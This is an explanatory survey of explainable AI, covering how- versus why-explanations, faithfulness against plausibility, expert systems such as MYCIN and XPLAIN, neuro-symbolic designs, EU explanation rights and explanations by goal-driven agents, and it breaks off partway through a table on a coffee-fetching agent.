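# Can AI systems explain why they behave as they do, and not only how they work?

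## What it means to explain why a system behaved as it did

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It began with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which drew conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. It revived in the 2010s, when programs that learn from data started to decide on loans, job applications and medical treatment. Much of this research produces how-descriptions, which are accounts of the steps or mechanism that turn a system's inputs into outputs. A why-explanation answers why a system did one thing rather than another, in terms of causes, goals, reasons or origins. Some researchers also want autonomous explanation, in which the system produces the why-explanation itself, without an analyst having to turn its outputs into a reason. The person receiving the explanation may still ask questions and reply.

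Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. A network's behaviour depends on a great many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a particular input. A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can answer questions in ordinary sentences, including questions about itself.

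### One refusal and its true answers

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on requests for higher credit-card limits. A customer with a limit of €2,000 asks for €5,000. The network receives her income, her payment record, the age of her account and the share of her current limit she has used, and it computes a 9% chance that she will default. The bank's cut-off is 6%, so the system refuses her request. She asks why, and at least six answers are true.

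| Kind of answer | The answer in this case | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The network combined her data with its weights, layer by layer, arrived at 9% and exceeded the cut-off of 6%. | The program and its activations |
| Deciding input | She has spent 92% of her limit. At 60%, with all else unchanged, the system would have approved the request. | Reruns of the network on altered data |
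| Contrast | Another customer with the same income, payment record and 92% balance got his increase, because his account is nine years old and hers is one. | A comparison of the two cases |
| Goal | The bank wanted a system that keeps losses from unpaid debt low. | The bank's instructions to its developers |
| Training | In the bank's past records, customers with new accounts and high balances defaulted more often, and training set the weights accordingly. | The training data and procedure |
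| Policy | The bank does not lend more to people who are likely to fall behind, which protects them as well as the bank. | The bank's lending rules |

The description of the steps shows how the system reached its decision. The answers about her balance and about the other customer rest on counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the actual case that show whether the behaviour would change. The two answers name different inputs, but they don't contradict each other because they make different comparisons. The first compares the customer's case with one in which she has less debt, and the second compares it with that of the man who got his increase, whose account differs in age.

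The policy answer is a justification, an account of why the refusal is reasonable, whether or not that reason produced it. It would be just as true if the network had reacted to her postcode. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what the field can learn from philosophy and psychology, distinguishes justification from explanation on the same ground.

One question can have several true answers. Aristotle sorted them into four kinds, which Miller illustrates by asking why a pen contains ink. It does so because its material stops the ink from leaking, because it is a pen and pens contain ink, because somebody filled it, and because pens are for writing. Miller points out that a designer has to know which kind of answer a question calls for, since an answer of another kind can be correct and still not address what the person asked.

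### Four kinds of system

Systems differ in how much they help a person reach any of these answers. For *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) searched ten years of conference proceedings in machine learning, language processing, computer vision and cognitive science for words such as "explain". They found that researchers sometimes used these words for probing a mechanism and sometimes for relating an output to a particular input. In response, they described three existing kinds of system and proposed a fourth as the goal.

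A system is opaque when people cannot see how it gets from input to output. The bank's network is opaque if the supplier that licenses it keeps its workings secret, or if inspecting the code does not help anyone understand how it reaches its results.

In an interpretable system, a user can see, study and understand the mathematics that links inputs to outputs. A regression model is interpretable because it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a user can compare the weights. Interpreting a system takes technical knowledge, however, and Doran and colleagues thought it unlikely that most users could interpret a deep neural network.

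A comprehensible system produces symbols, usually words or images, along with its output to help the user relate the input to the output. If the bank's system printed "high balance, new account" beside the refusal, it would be comprehensible to some degree, even with its workings hidden. How comprehensible it is depends on the user, who has to connect the symbols using her own knowledge. Doran and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who explains a diagnosis to a patient with a few high-level indicators but gives colleagues the technical reasoning from the test results.

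A truly explainable system would construct a line of reasoning from input features that people understand to the decision, without needing a person to complete it. Doran and colleagues suggested building one by attaching a reasoning engine to a comprehensible system.

Two claims of unequal strength support this last category. One concerns decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no tests and so produce readable rules, such as "refuse if the account is under two years old and the customer has spent over 90% of the limit." Doran and colleagues hold that such rules help explain how a system decides but not why. Yet a refused customer can see from this rule that a lower balance would have changed the result, which answers one question about why she was refused. She cannot learn from it why the bank uses such a rule. Doran and colleagues do not argue that how and why differ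 in kind, and they describe reasoning as critical to explaining "why or how" an event occurred.

They also claim that interpretable and comprehensible systems "enable explanations of decisions, but do not yield explanations themselves". People supply the missing reasoning from their own backgrounds, so they may explain the same decision differently. One analyst might read "high balance, new account" as a sign that the customer is short of money, while another reads it as a sign that the bank has too little information about her. Nothing in the output shows which reading is right. This argument holds whether or not "why" is a different kind of question from "how", and it is the better reason for wanting systems that complete their own explanations.

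### The dispute over "how" and "why"

Some philosophers think explaining why a system behaved as it did differs in kind from explaining how it works, because reasons are not mechanisms. Miller reports Daniel Dennett's argument that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, but their roundness has no purpose. Ball bearings are round because designers wanted them to be, and the physics of steel doesn't include that reason.

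Fritz Heider, a founder of the study of how people explain behaviour, observed that someone with an intention who meets an obstacle will try another way to the same end. In an example that Miller takes from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, Romeo would climb or knock down a wall between him and Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn towards a magnet would stop at a wall. Knowing Romeo's reason therefore lets us predict what he will do when his first route fails, which we couldn't do from a description of that route alone. On some accounts, giving a reason also means taking responsibility for the act.

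The opposing view is that a "why" question requires nothing more than a causal account at the right level and fitted to the question. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, make the philosophical half of this case by arguing against the idea that explanation is a fixed relation between facts, which holds or fails regardless of who is asking. Robert Nozick had proposed such a relation, in which nothing explains itself, no two things explain each other, and the first link in a chain of explanations explains the last, however long the chain. Besold and Uckelman respond with two equivalent mathematical statements, the Axiom of Choice and Zorn's Lemma. Either can explain the other, and which one does so depends partly on which the learner met first. They add that in a long enough chain, each link may explain the next while the first no longer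 explains the last.

Besold and Uckelman argue that whether a reason counts as an explanation depends on the situation of the person who asks. In a physics lesson, the answer to "Why is that car red?" may be the wavelength of the light. It may be "because someone painted it" if the police have been looking for a blue car, or "the dealer had no other colour" if friends know that the owner dislikes red. The reason must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and at least approximate the truth. "The algorithm said no" gives a refused loan applicant a true reason but doesn't explain the refusal, much as "because I said so" doesn't explain to a child why they can't have more sweets.

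Miller surveyed more than 250 publications for evidence of how people explain events. His most consequential finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and which answers are good depends on the alternative they have in mind. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot accounts equally well for both. Explanations are also selective. People hardly ever expect the complete cause of an event, and settle for one or two causes out of very many. Finally, explanation is social. The explainer passes knowledge to another person in an exchange, and shapes it around what that person seems to believe already.

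Miller distinguishes "how" from "why" by the reasoning each requires, adapting a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. To explain how an event came about, one works out which causes it would not have happened without. To explain why, one has to imagine undoing what happened, put other causes in its place and check whether the event would still occur. Miller considers the second task harder, but both are about causes.

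The causal view accounts well for the credit case. "What for?" has an answer there, but the purpose is the bank's, just as the purpose of a ball bearing's roundness is its designer's, and the bank's purpose is part of the causal history of the refusal. The view cannot account for the policy answer, because whether it is right to refuse credit to people who may fall behind is not a question about causes at any level. The advocates of reasons also have a stronger case with systems that pursue a goal and change course when something blocks them, because Heider's test could apply to those systems and not only to their makers.

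Besold and Uckelman openly accept a drawback of the pragmatic account. If explanation depends on what a particular person knows and wants, no one can decide for someone else whether something counts as an explanation, and no single answer is certain to work for everybody. A standard paragraph at the end of every refusal letter will therefore fail to explain the decision to some readers.

### What autonomous explanation demands

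A system that explains itself without an analyst has to do four things, and the research has advanced very unevenly on them.

The system has to understand the question, but a customer who asks "why?" doesn't say what she is comparing the outcome with. She may mean why the system refused rather than approved, why it refused outright rather than offering €3,000, why it refused her while approving a colleague, or why it refused this year when it raised her limit last year. Each calls for a different comparison. The philosopher Peter Lipton showed that if every "why this?" meant "why this rather than not this?", a proper answer would have to list all the causes. So the system must ask her which contrast she means, or infer it, for instance from what is unusual about the case. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, disagree that there is always a contrast. They hold that people who ask out of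 curiosity may want the whole chain of causes, while people surprised by an outcome usually want a contrast.

To explain why it behaved as it did, a system has to find a true answer. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define an actual cause in a way that a program can apply. Informally, their definition requires that the supposed cause and the event both occurred, that the event would not have occurred if the cause had been different, and that the cause contains nothing superfluous. The customer's 92% balance and the one-year-old account each meet all three conditions, so the definition identifies two causes without ranking them. "A 92% balance and an address in Vienna" fails the third condition if the address made no difference.

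Miller calls this search for causes "causal attribution" and regards it as often the easiest part of the work, because the causes can be read from the underlying model. That is fair for a program built on explicit rules, such as MYCIN, the medical expert system of the 1970s, but much less so for a neural network. Although anyone with access can read every weight, Besold and Uckelman pointed out in 2018 that no method ensured that a network's internal representations matched anything a person would recognise. Miller's remedy is a "model of self", a simpler record of the system's own decision-making that exists only for explanation. This record may only approximate that process, and a question about training would need another record of how the system learned.

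Then the system has to choose an answer and word it for this person. Of the two causes, the balance is more useful for the customer to hear about, since she can pay it down but cannot make her account older. A regulator who suspects that the bank disadvantages young people would want to hear about the age of the account. Miller reports that statistical generalisations leave people unsatisfied unless a cause accompanies them, so "nine in a hundred customers like you default" is a poor reply to either of them, even when it is accurate.

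Finally, an explanation may prompt follow-up questions. Miller imagines a conversation with a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders. A person asks why it labelled an image a spider and not a beetle, and the program cites the eight legs. Asked how it arrived at eight, it highlights the legs it counted in the picture. Asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it refers to the examples in its training set. The person objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that its function is to classify only arthropods. Over four turns, the questions move from the features of a category to how the program detects them, then to its training and its purpose. The program also has to keep track of what it has already said.

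The hardest of these demands is now finding a true explanation. Language models can handle loosely worded questions, adapt their wording to the reader and keep up a conversation, all of which older systems did badly or not at all. A language model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action is called a self-explanation, and its fluency is not evidence that it is true.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

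Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the behaviour. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces or satisfies a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the bank's system gives the customer's low income as the reason for refusing her. She will probably believe it. An engineer then raises the income in her file step by step and reruns the network, and the result is a refusal every time. Her income alone did not decide the matter, so the explanation misled her. A printout of all the weights and activations would be entirely faithful, but she could not use it.

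A rationale is a human-sounding reason given after the fact, with no guarantee that it reflects the actual workings. People readily produce rationales for their own decisions. Besold and Uckelman remark that we do not generally accept them as adequate explanations, and there is no obvious reason to be more lenient with a machine.

Designers can, however, have an incentive to be lenient about whether an explanation is true. Miller notes that if they want an explanation to create trust, persuading the person may matter more to them than conveying the true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation might even serve them better. The bank wants the customer to accept its decision, but she wants to know what to change. If a false explanation leads her to look for a better-paid job, she could be refused again.

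Besold and Uckelman's criteria show how easily plausibility and truth can be confused. They require that an explanation communicate effectively, that it be sufficiently accurate and sufficiently truthful, and that it leave the user with the impression that her search is over. The last requirement concerns only plausibility. They expressly leave aside how much truth is sufficient. A workable approach is to allow explanations to omit details but not to invent them. A doctor who leaves out the biochemistry when talking to a patient has simplified, but what she says is still true. An explanation that names an input which played no part in the decision is false, even if it is short or sounds helpful.

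The European Union's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute about such a mismatch in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the information it sent her showed very good credit standing, which could hardly explain the refusal. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

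### What European law requires

European law mixes "how" with "why". Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone takes a significant decision about them. The Court of Justice read this as a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", which neither a bare algorithm nor a detailed account of every step provides. Such an explanation describes how the system reached its decision, faithfully but in terms a lay reader can understand. Its purpose is closer to "why", because the judges wanted people to understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it. They suggested that it could be enough to tell the woman in the case how far different data would have changed her result. Article 86 of the AI Act (consolidated text,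 AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) covers decisions that a company or authority bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. It grants "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, which could include both how and why. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) interprets it as a fallback for cases that the GDPR right does not reach. Article 86 falls under the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then. Both laws place the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system. Its staff may write the explanation, and neither law requires the system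 to explain itself.

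## Explaining from domain knowledge recorded in the system

An expert system could accurately explain a conclusion by looking up which of its rules it had used. MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics, answered questions about its conclusions this way.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN's rules linked findings to conclusions, and each conclusion carried a number of up to 1 for the strength of the evidence. The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about the organism's identity and checked their conditions. Any condition it had not yet settled became a new goal, which it pursued through further rules or by asking the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the "history tree" the program kept of this work, which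 recorded every goal, the rules it had tried and why any of them had failed.

When a doctor typed WHY in response to a question, MYCIN moved up the tree, from the question to the rule that needed the answer and the goal behind that rule. When the doctor typed HOW, MYCIN moved down the tree, from an established fact to the rule or doctor's answer that established it.

In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and printed Rule 037. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under the rule, if the patient had also not caught the infection in hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae,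 a large family of bacteria. The doctor typed WHY again. MYCIN went up a level in its chain of rules and replied that it needed the category to identify the organism, using Rule 003. The doctor then asked HOW it had established that the organism was facultative, and MYCIN went down to Rule 027, which had supplied evidence of 0.8. When the doctor asked HOW it had established the gram stain, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

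These answers were faithful because MYCIN took them from a record of the rules it had run. They were also readable because the rules used medical terms. The team had built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English without anyone writing a separate explanation for it.

However, MYCIN interpreted every WHY as "Which rule needs this information, and what does that rule conclude?" It printed this interpretation before its answer, so the doctor could at least see which question it was answering. It didn't have the knowledge to answer any other question.

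### What the tetracycline rule left out

One of MYCIN's rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic that accumulates in growing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule and the child's age, but it contained no information about teeth. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN could prescribe correctly without this information. However, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule also knows when to break it, such as when the infection may kill the child and discoloured teeth are the lesser harm.

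Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and saw how much knowledge the rules left out. He sorted the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support.

| Missing knowledge | What it covers | A question MYCIN could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The plan for deciding which goals and hypotheses to pursue first | Why do you consider meningitis before you know that the infection is bacterial? |
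| Structure | The classes of findings and diseases to which a strategy refers | Which causes of bacterial meningitis are unusual? |
| Support | The causal and social facts that justify a rule | Why shouldn't young children take tetracycline? |

MYCIN contained some of the strategy, but only in the order of a rule's conditions. The rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17, because the people who wrote it assumed that children are not alcoholics. The program treated the age check as one more condition and had no record of its purpose. The order of the rules themselves had no purpose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so the true answer to "Why did you ask about alcohol before steroids?" could be that one rule had a lower number, which caused the order of the questions but was not anyone's reason for it.

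When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or offered slow and tentative rationalisations. Clancey concluded that experts do not work through such justifications when they treat ordinary cases. A justification can also help people without being true. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember a sound association.

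Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as NEOMYCIN, which kept strategies separate from medical facts. One of its general rules was to pursue unusual causes if there were any. For bacterial meningitis, the label "unusual causes" retrieved a list of organisms, and the same rule could apply to other diseases. The group needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the old rules were for.

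Clancey also wrote a program that restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. For a rule linking alcoholism to one bacterium, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible. A reader still had to know how the bacterium gets from the lungs to the brain's membranes. Clancey saw no natural point at which to stop adding such detail, since explaining the tetracycline rule soon involves chemical bonding. He suggested stopping at an idea the learner already has, such as an undesirable change to the body.

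### The trials of 1979

William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found the same gap by watching people use the Digitalis Advisor, a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. An effective dose is close to a poisonous one, and some conditions make a patient more sensitive to the drug, so the program reduced the dose when it found such a condition.

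In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows (doctors in specialist training) ran the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered himself. He recorded and transcribed the sessions but did not analyse them formally, so they show some of the kinds of question users ask but not how often each kind arises (Swartout, 1981, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*).

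Some questions were about method, such as how the program calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the patient's body. Others asked for a justification, such as why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. People were also unsure what the program's questions meant. When asked whether kidney function was stable, one participant was unsure whether "stable" covered a patient whose kidney function was abnormal but not changing.

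The Digitalis Advisor could answer questions about method by translating its code into English. This avoided a problem with prewritten explanations, which a programmer may forget to update after changing the code. But the translation included bookkeeping steps, such as adding a thyroid disorder to a list, that were more likely to confuse a doctor than to help. When asked why it requested the patient's calcium level, the program answered that it was beginning therapy, which involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. It had no information about why calcium matters. Swartout compares this with baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

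### How XPLAIN justified a dose

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) presents a system that could answer the requests for justification. An automatic programmer, the Writer, wrote the dosing program and recorded how it did so. People still supplied the medical knowledge and divided it between two stores.

The domain model held textbook facts but no instructions about what to do. For example, low potassium in the blood, high calcium and more digitalis each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

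The domain principles held the instructions in a general form. One principle, whose goal was to anticipate drug toxicity, contained nothing specific to digitalis. Its "domain rationale" was a pattern that picked out every finding that can cause a dangerous change the drug can also cause. Its method was to reduce the dose if the patient had such a finding and otherwise maintain it.

The Writer began with the abstract goal "administer digitalis" and broke it down into more specific goals, including anticipating toxicity. It compared the pattern with the domain model and found that low potassium and high calcium both matched it. It then filled in the method for each, which produced instructions such as "if potassium is low, reduce the dose of digitalis". It kept breaking goals down until it reached basic operations such as multiplication.

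A patient may have low potassium and high calcium at once, so the Writer also had to combine the two reductions. If one condition caused the other, reducing the dose for both would count a single problem twice. The Writer found no such link in the domain model, but it did find that the effects add up, so it placed one reduction after the other. It also required each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below 1, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. In one of Swartout's examples, a calcium reading of 13 exceeded the threshold of 11, and the program multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. If the reduction for low potassium used the same factor, the dose would fall to 0.16.

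The Writer's record, called the refinement structure, was a tree with the abstract goal at the top and the basic operations at the bottom. It included the facts that had matched each pattern. When a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN located the current step in the tree and stated the goal above it: "The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity." It then explained, from the matched facts, that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation, and that more digitalis also increases automaticity. Finally, it stated the step, which was to reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the doctor then asked the same question about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

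XPLAIN's justifications were also faithful, because the facts they cited were what caused the program to reduce the dose for low potassium. If someone deleted the link between potassium and automaticity and ran the Writer again, the new program would no longer check potassium.

The need for justifications also exposed a mistake. The old Digitalis Advisor treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a condition that increases sensitivity to the drug. When Swartout tried to add this rule to the domain model, it failed the requirement that the effects add up. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, which calls for a different correction. The old program could describe exactly how it adjusted for myxedema, but that description had not revealed the error.

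XPLAIN did not address the questions about the meaning of terms, which require a system to model how the user's understanding of a word such as "stable" may differ from the system's use of it. XPLAIN also could not explain the checks behind its choice to reduce a dose twice, although Swartout acknowledged that this was a medical matter doctors might ask about. The Writer recreated major parts of the Digitalis Advisor but not all of it. Swartout supported his claim of better explanations by comparing examples from the old and new programs, which makes the improvement easy to see but does not measure whether doctors understood more.

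### The design history in Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout and his colleagues at the University of Southern California extended this approach in the Explainable Expert Systems project. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris names "no design record" as a basic flaw of ordinary expert systems. In these systems, the builder combines general knowledge into specific rules in their head, and nobody writes the reasoning down. The project's automatic program writer recorded how it applied each general plan to a particular case and how it reformulated a goal when no plan fitted.

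One of the project's demonstrations gave advice on improving programs written in Lisp. It advised a user who wanted a program that was easier to maintain to replace the command `setq` with `setf`. The system had no plan for applying every change that improves maintainability, so it divided these changes into two groups that together covered them all. For one group, it replaced "improves maintainability" with its domain model's definition, that the new command has a more general use than the old one. It then listed the changes that met this definition, including `setq` to `setf`. The resulting design history contained every step.

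When the user asked why, the system answered that it was trying to make the program easier to maintain, and this change would help. The user asked why again. MYCIN would have answered with a higher goal, but this system treated the question as being about its last statement. It gave the definition and added that `setf` can assign a value to more kinds of variable than `setq`. The project also stored the plan behind each explanation, and Johanna Moore and Swartout used these plans to handle follow-up questions.

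Paris claims that such explanations are "always guaranteed to be accurate", because the system generates them from the knowledge it runs on. The guarantee covers how the system arrived at its advice, but not whether the advice is good. Paris concedes that some programmers would disagree that `setf` makes a program easier to maintain, and argues that these programmers especially need to see the rationale. The project built only demonstration-sized systems, including prototypes for diagnosing computer networks and for assisting cardiologists in intensive care.

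### Justifications as design rationales

Clancey (1993) revisited his work on MYCIN in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. He still accepted the division into strategy, structure and support, but he no longer regarded support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He preferred to call a justification a design rationale, which states how an earlier version of the model fell short in use and why its developers changed it. As circumstances change, people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule, so its justification has to remain open to revision.

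The correction for myxedema fits this description well. Its rationale would record that the old program adjusted for the disease as a sensitivity, that this conflicted with how the disease works, and that the developers therefore moved the correction. Such a record answers the contrastive question of why the program does this now rather than what it did before. Swartout had made a similar proposal in 1983, which was to keep old versions of a program together with the reasons for each change, so that a doctor returning after a long absence could ask why the reduction for slightly low potassium had become smaller.

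Clancey had also once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later thought the printout contained the team's representations of what three doctors knew. He had treated experts as the source of knowledge and users as its recipients, although both could maintain it together. If he were starting again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to find cases where it failed and explain why.

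### Why trained networks have no such record

XPLAIN and its successor could justify what they did because a program had reasoned from stored facts and principles to specific actions, and had kept that reasoning. Training a network involves no such step. The developers of the bank's credit network can save the data, the code and every intermediate set of weights, and so have a complete record of its training. But that record won't contain the reasoning that a customer who has used up her limit may be short of money and is therefore a greater risk, because training needed only the correlation between used-up limits and risk.

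Swartout considered whether a program could work backwards from finished code to the reasons for it, and saw two obstacles. The program would need about as much knowledge of the subject as XPLAIN had. It would also have to infer the reasoning from the result, and more than one line of reasoning might fit. Swartout had in mind code with variable names like "serum calcium". The weights of a network have no such names, so the ambiguity is worse. Researchers may still find out what a network computes, but only by experiment, whereas XPLAIN could look it up.

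### Adding a reasoning engine to a network

Doran and colleagues proposed supplying the missing knowledge from outside the network. In their design, the network produces a decision along with symbols that describe the input. A reasoning engine looks up these symbols in a knowledge base of relationships between concepts and deduces how they relate to the decision. Suppose a network labels a photograph "factory" and also produces the words "machine", "conveyor belt" and "worker". The engine could use stored facts about what factories contain to derive that the photograph shows a place where people make goods. It could then present this derivation as the explanation, so that the user doesn't have to connect the words herself.

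The engine can deduce a good justification that played no part in producing the output. For example, all the factory pictures in the training data might have come from one photographer, and the network might respond to the watermark in the corner. The engine receives only the label and the three words, so it derives the same explanation for this network as for one that responds to the machines. Adding facts to the knowledge base would make the derivation more detailed but no more faithful. A user who relied on the explanation would wrongly expect the network to recognise a factory in a picture without the watermark.

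Researchers on expert systems had already deliberately separated explanations from the reasoning behind a result. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that a trace of problem-solving steps suits the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it, and that a good explanation often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning and add information to support the result. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, went further with a tool that did not use the trace. It reconstructed possible lines of reasoning that might justify the parts of a production plan a user questioned. Such a justification may be enough for someone deciding whether to use the plan, because a sound argument for a plan is a reason to adopt it however it was produced, but it does not tell an engineer why the planning program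 chose that plan.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that justifications of this kind are full explanations. It reasons that people explain a remark without reporting the activity of their neurons, so a language model need not report its activations either. On this view, a model's justification that is consistent with the structure of the subject matter is correct in the same sense as any causal explanation.

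The comparison with people shows that an explanation can be at a higher level than the mechanism. MYCIN's answers were also at a higher level, since they cited medical rules and left out the machine instructions that carried them out, but those rules had determined the result. In the example of the factory photograph, the statement that factories contain machines is true, but it did not produce the label, so it doesn't answer the user's question about the network.

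An engine's explanations can reflect the network more closely if the engine can query it. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that uses rule-based logic to explain a black-box model after the fact, and calls the model as a subroutine while it reasons. Its results can therefore depend on the model's responses. For the photograph, such a tool could remove the machines from the picture and find that the label stays the same.

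### Letting the reasoning produce the behaviour

The best reply to the objection is to have the reasoning engine make the decision and the network only supply the facts it reasons from. The derivation then produces the decision, which restores the property that made XPLAIN's justifications faithful.

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues take this approach in *Explaining Explaining* (2024). They reject after-the-fact explanations of black-box systems, quoting Babic and colleagues' point that these are "not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions". In their own agents, a knowledge-based layer interprets what the agent perceives, reasons about it and decides what to do, while a layer that relies largely on machine learning recognises objects and controls movement.

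In their demonstration, a man called Danny asks two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, to find the keys he has lost in his apartment. The ground vehicle has a stored plan for finding lost objects, but it can't start without information on what the object is, what it looks like and where somebody last saw it. Danny has told it only that it is looking for keys, so it asks him for the rest. Panels on the screen show the vehicle's interpretation of his request, its agenda and, in English, the steps of its reasoning. Anyone who wonders why it asked what the keys look like can see from these panels which unmet condition caused the question.

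The panels leave out whatever machine learning controls, including how the robots move and how they search a space. If a robot passed the keys without recognising them, a panel could show that it had registered no keys, but not why. The viewer also has to find the relevant line among several panels. Nirenburg and colleagues say their agents can also explain themselves in language, but this demonstration relies on the displays. The demonstration illustrates the design but does not test whether the displays help people understand the robots better.

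*Moxia* (2026) applies the same principle to mathematics. In this system, a language model may help to read the question, but a conventional program computes the answer and records each step of the derivation with the rule that permits it. For one counting problem, the language model contributed only the numbers 7 and 3. The component that writes the explanation has no access to the problem or the language model, so it can only put the recorded steps into words. Of 4,780 correct answers in the paper's test, 4,770 came with a derivation. For seven of the other ten, the system reported that no explanation was available. If the language model misreads a question, however, the derivation will accurately describe how the system solved a different problem from the one asked.

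A similar weakness affects any system in which a network supplies the facts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network detects pedestrians and red lights, and a logical rule then determines whether the car stops. If the network systematically mistook pedestrians for red lights and vice versa, the car would still stop whenever it should. Training on its actions would therefore not correct the error, even if the examples included every combination of lights and pedestrians. If the car stopped for a child, its explanation would falsely cite a red light, even though the rule is correct and the car followed it.

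A system takes a reasoning shortcut when it satisfies its rules but gives its symbols the wrong meanings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these shortcuts to symmetries in the rules that the system learns from. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits only from the fact that two of them add up to 3. If it reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, the sum is still 3. An example in which two 1s add up to 2 would break the symmetry, because the mistaken reading would give 4. If a symmetry remains, someone has to check directly that the network's symbols mean what their labels suggest.

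*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) proposes labelling the parts of an explanation to show which ones readers can rely on. It is a research agenda for business processes that auditors have to check, where formal rules control the sequence of steps and a language model judges the evidence. The rules leave a trace that is faithful by construction, but the language model's account of its own judgement is a reconstruction that may not be faithful. In the car example, the step from "red light" to "stop" would be labelled as more reliable than the claim that there was a red light.

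## Explaining actions by goals, beliefs and plans

People usually explain an action by what the person wanted and believed. For example, she took an umbrella because she wanted to stay dry and thought it would rain. Some programs choose their actions using goals and beliefs that programmers have written into them. Explanations that cite those goals and beliefs can be as faithful to the program as MYCIN's explanations, which cited its own rules.

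### Reasons in a plan tree

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program with a store of beliefs about its surroundings, a set of goals (its desires) and ready-made plans for reaching them. Its intentions are the plans it is carrying out. Its plans form a tree, with the overall goal at the top, subgoals below it and single actions at the bottom.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) describes an agent whose goal is to get coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card. The agent can get better coffee from a colleague, Ann, if she is in her office, or buy good coffee from a shop if it has money. On one occasion Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. It takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

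Someone asks why it took its own card. The algorithm finds that action in the tree, works upwards from it and collects six factors.

| Factor | Where the algorithm finds it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | The goals above the action | It wanted kitchen coffee. |
| Beliefs | The conditions that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative | A staff card was available. It had its own card. Ann was not in her office. |
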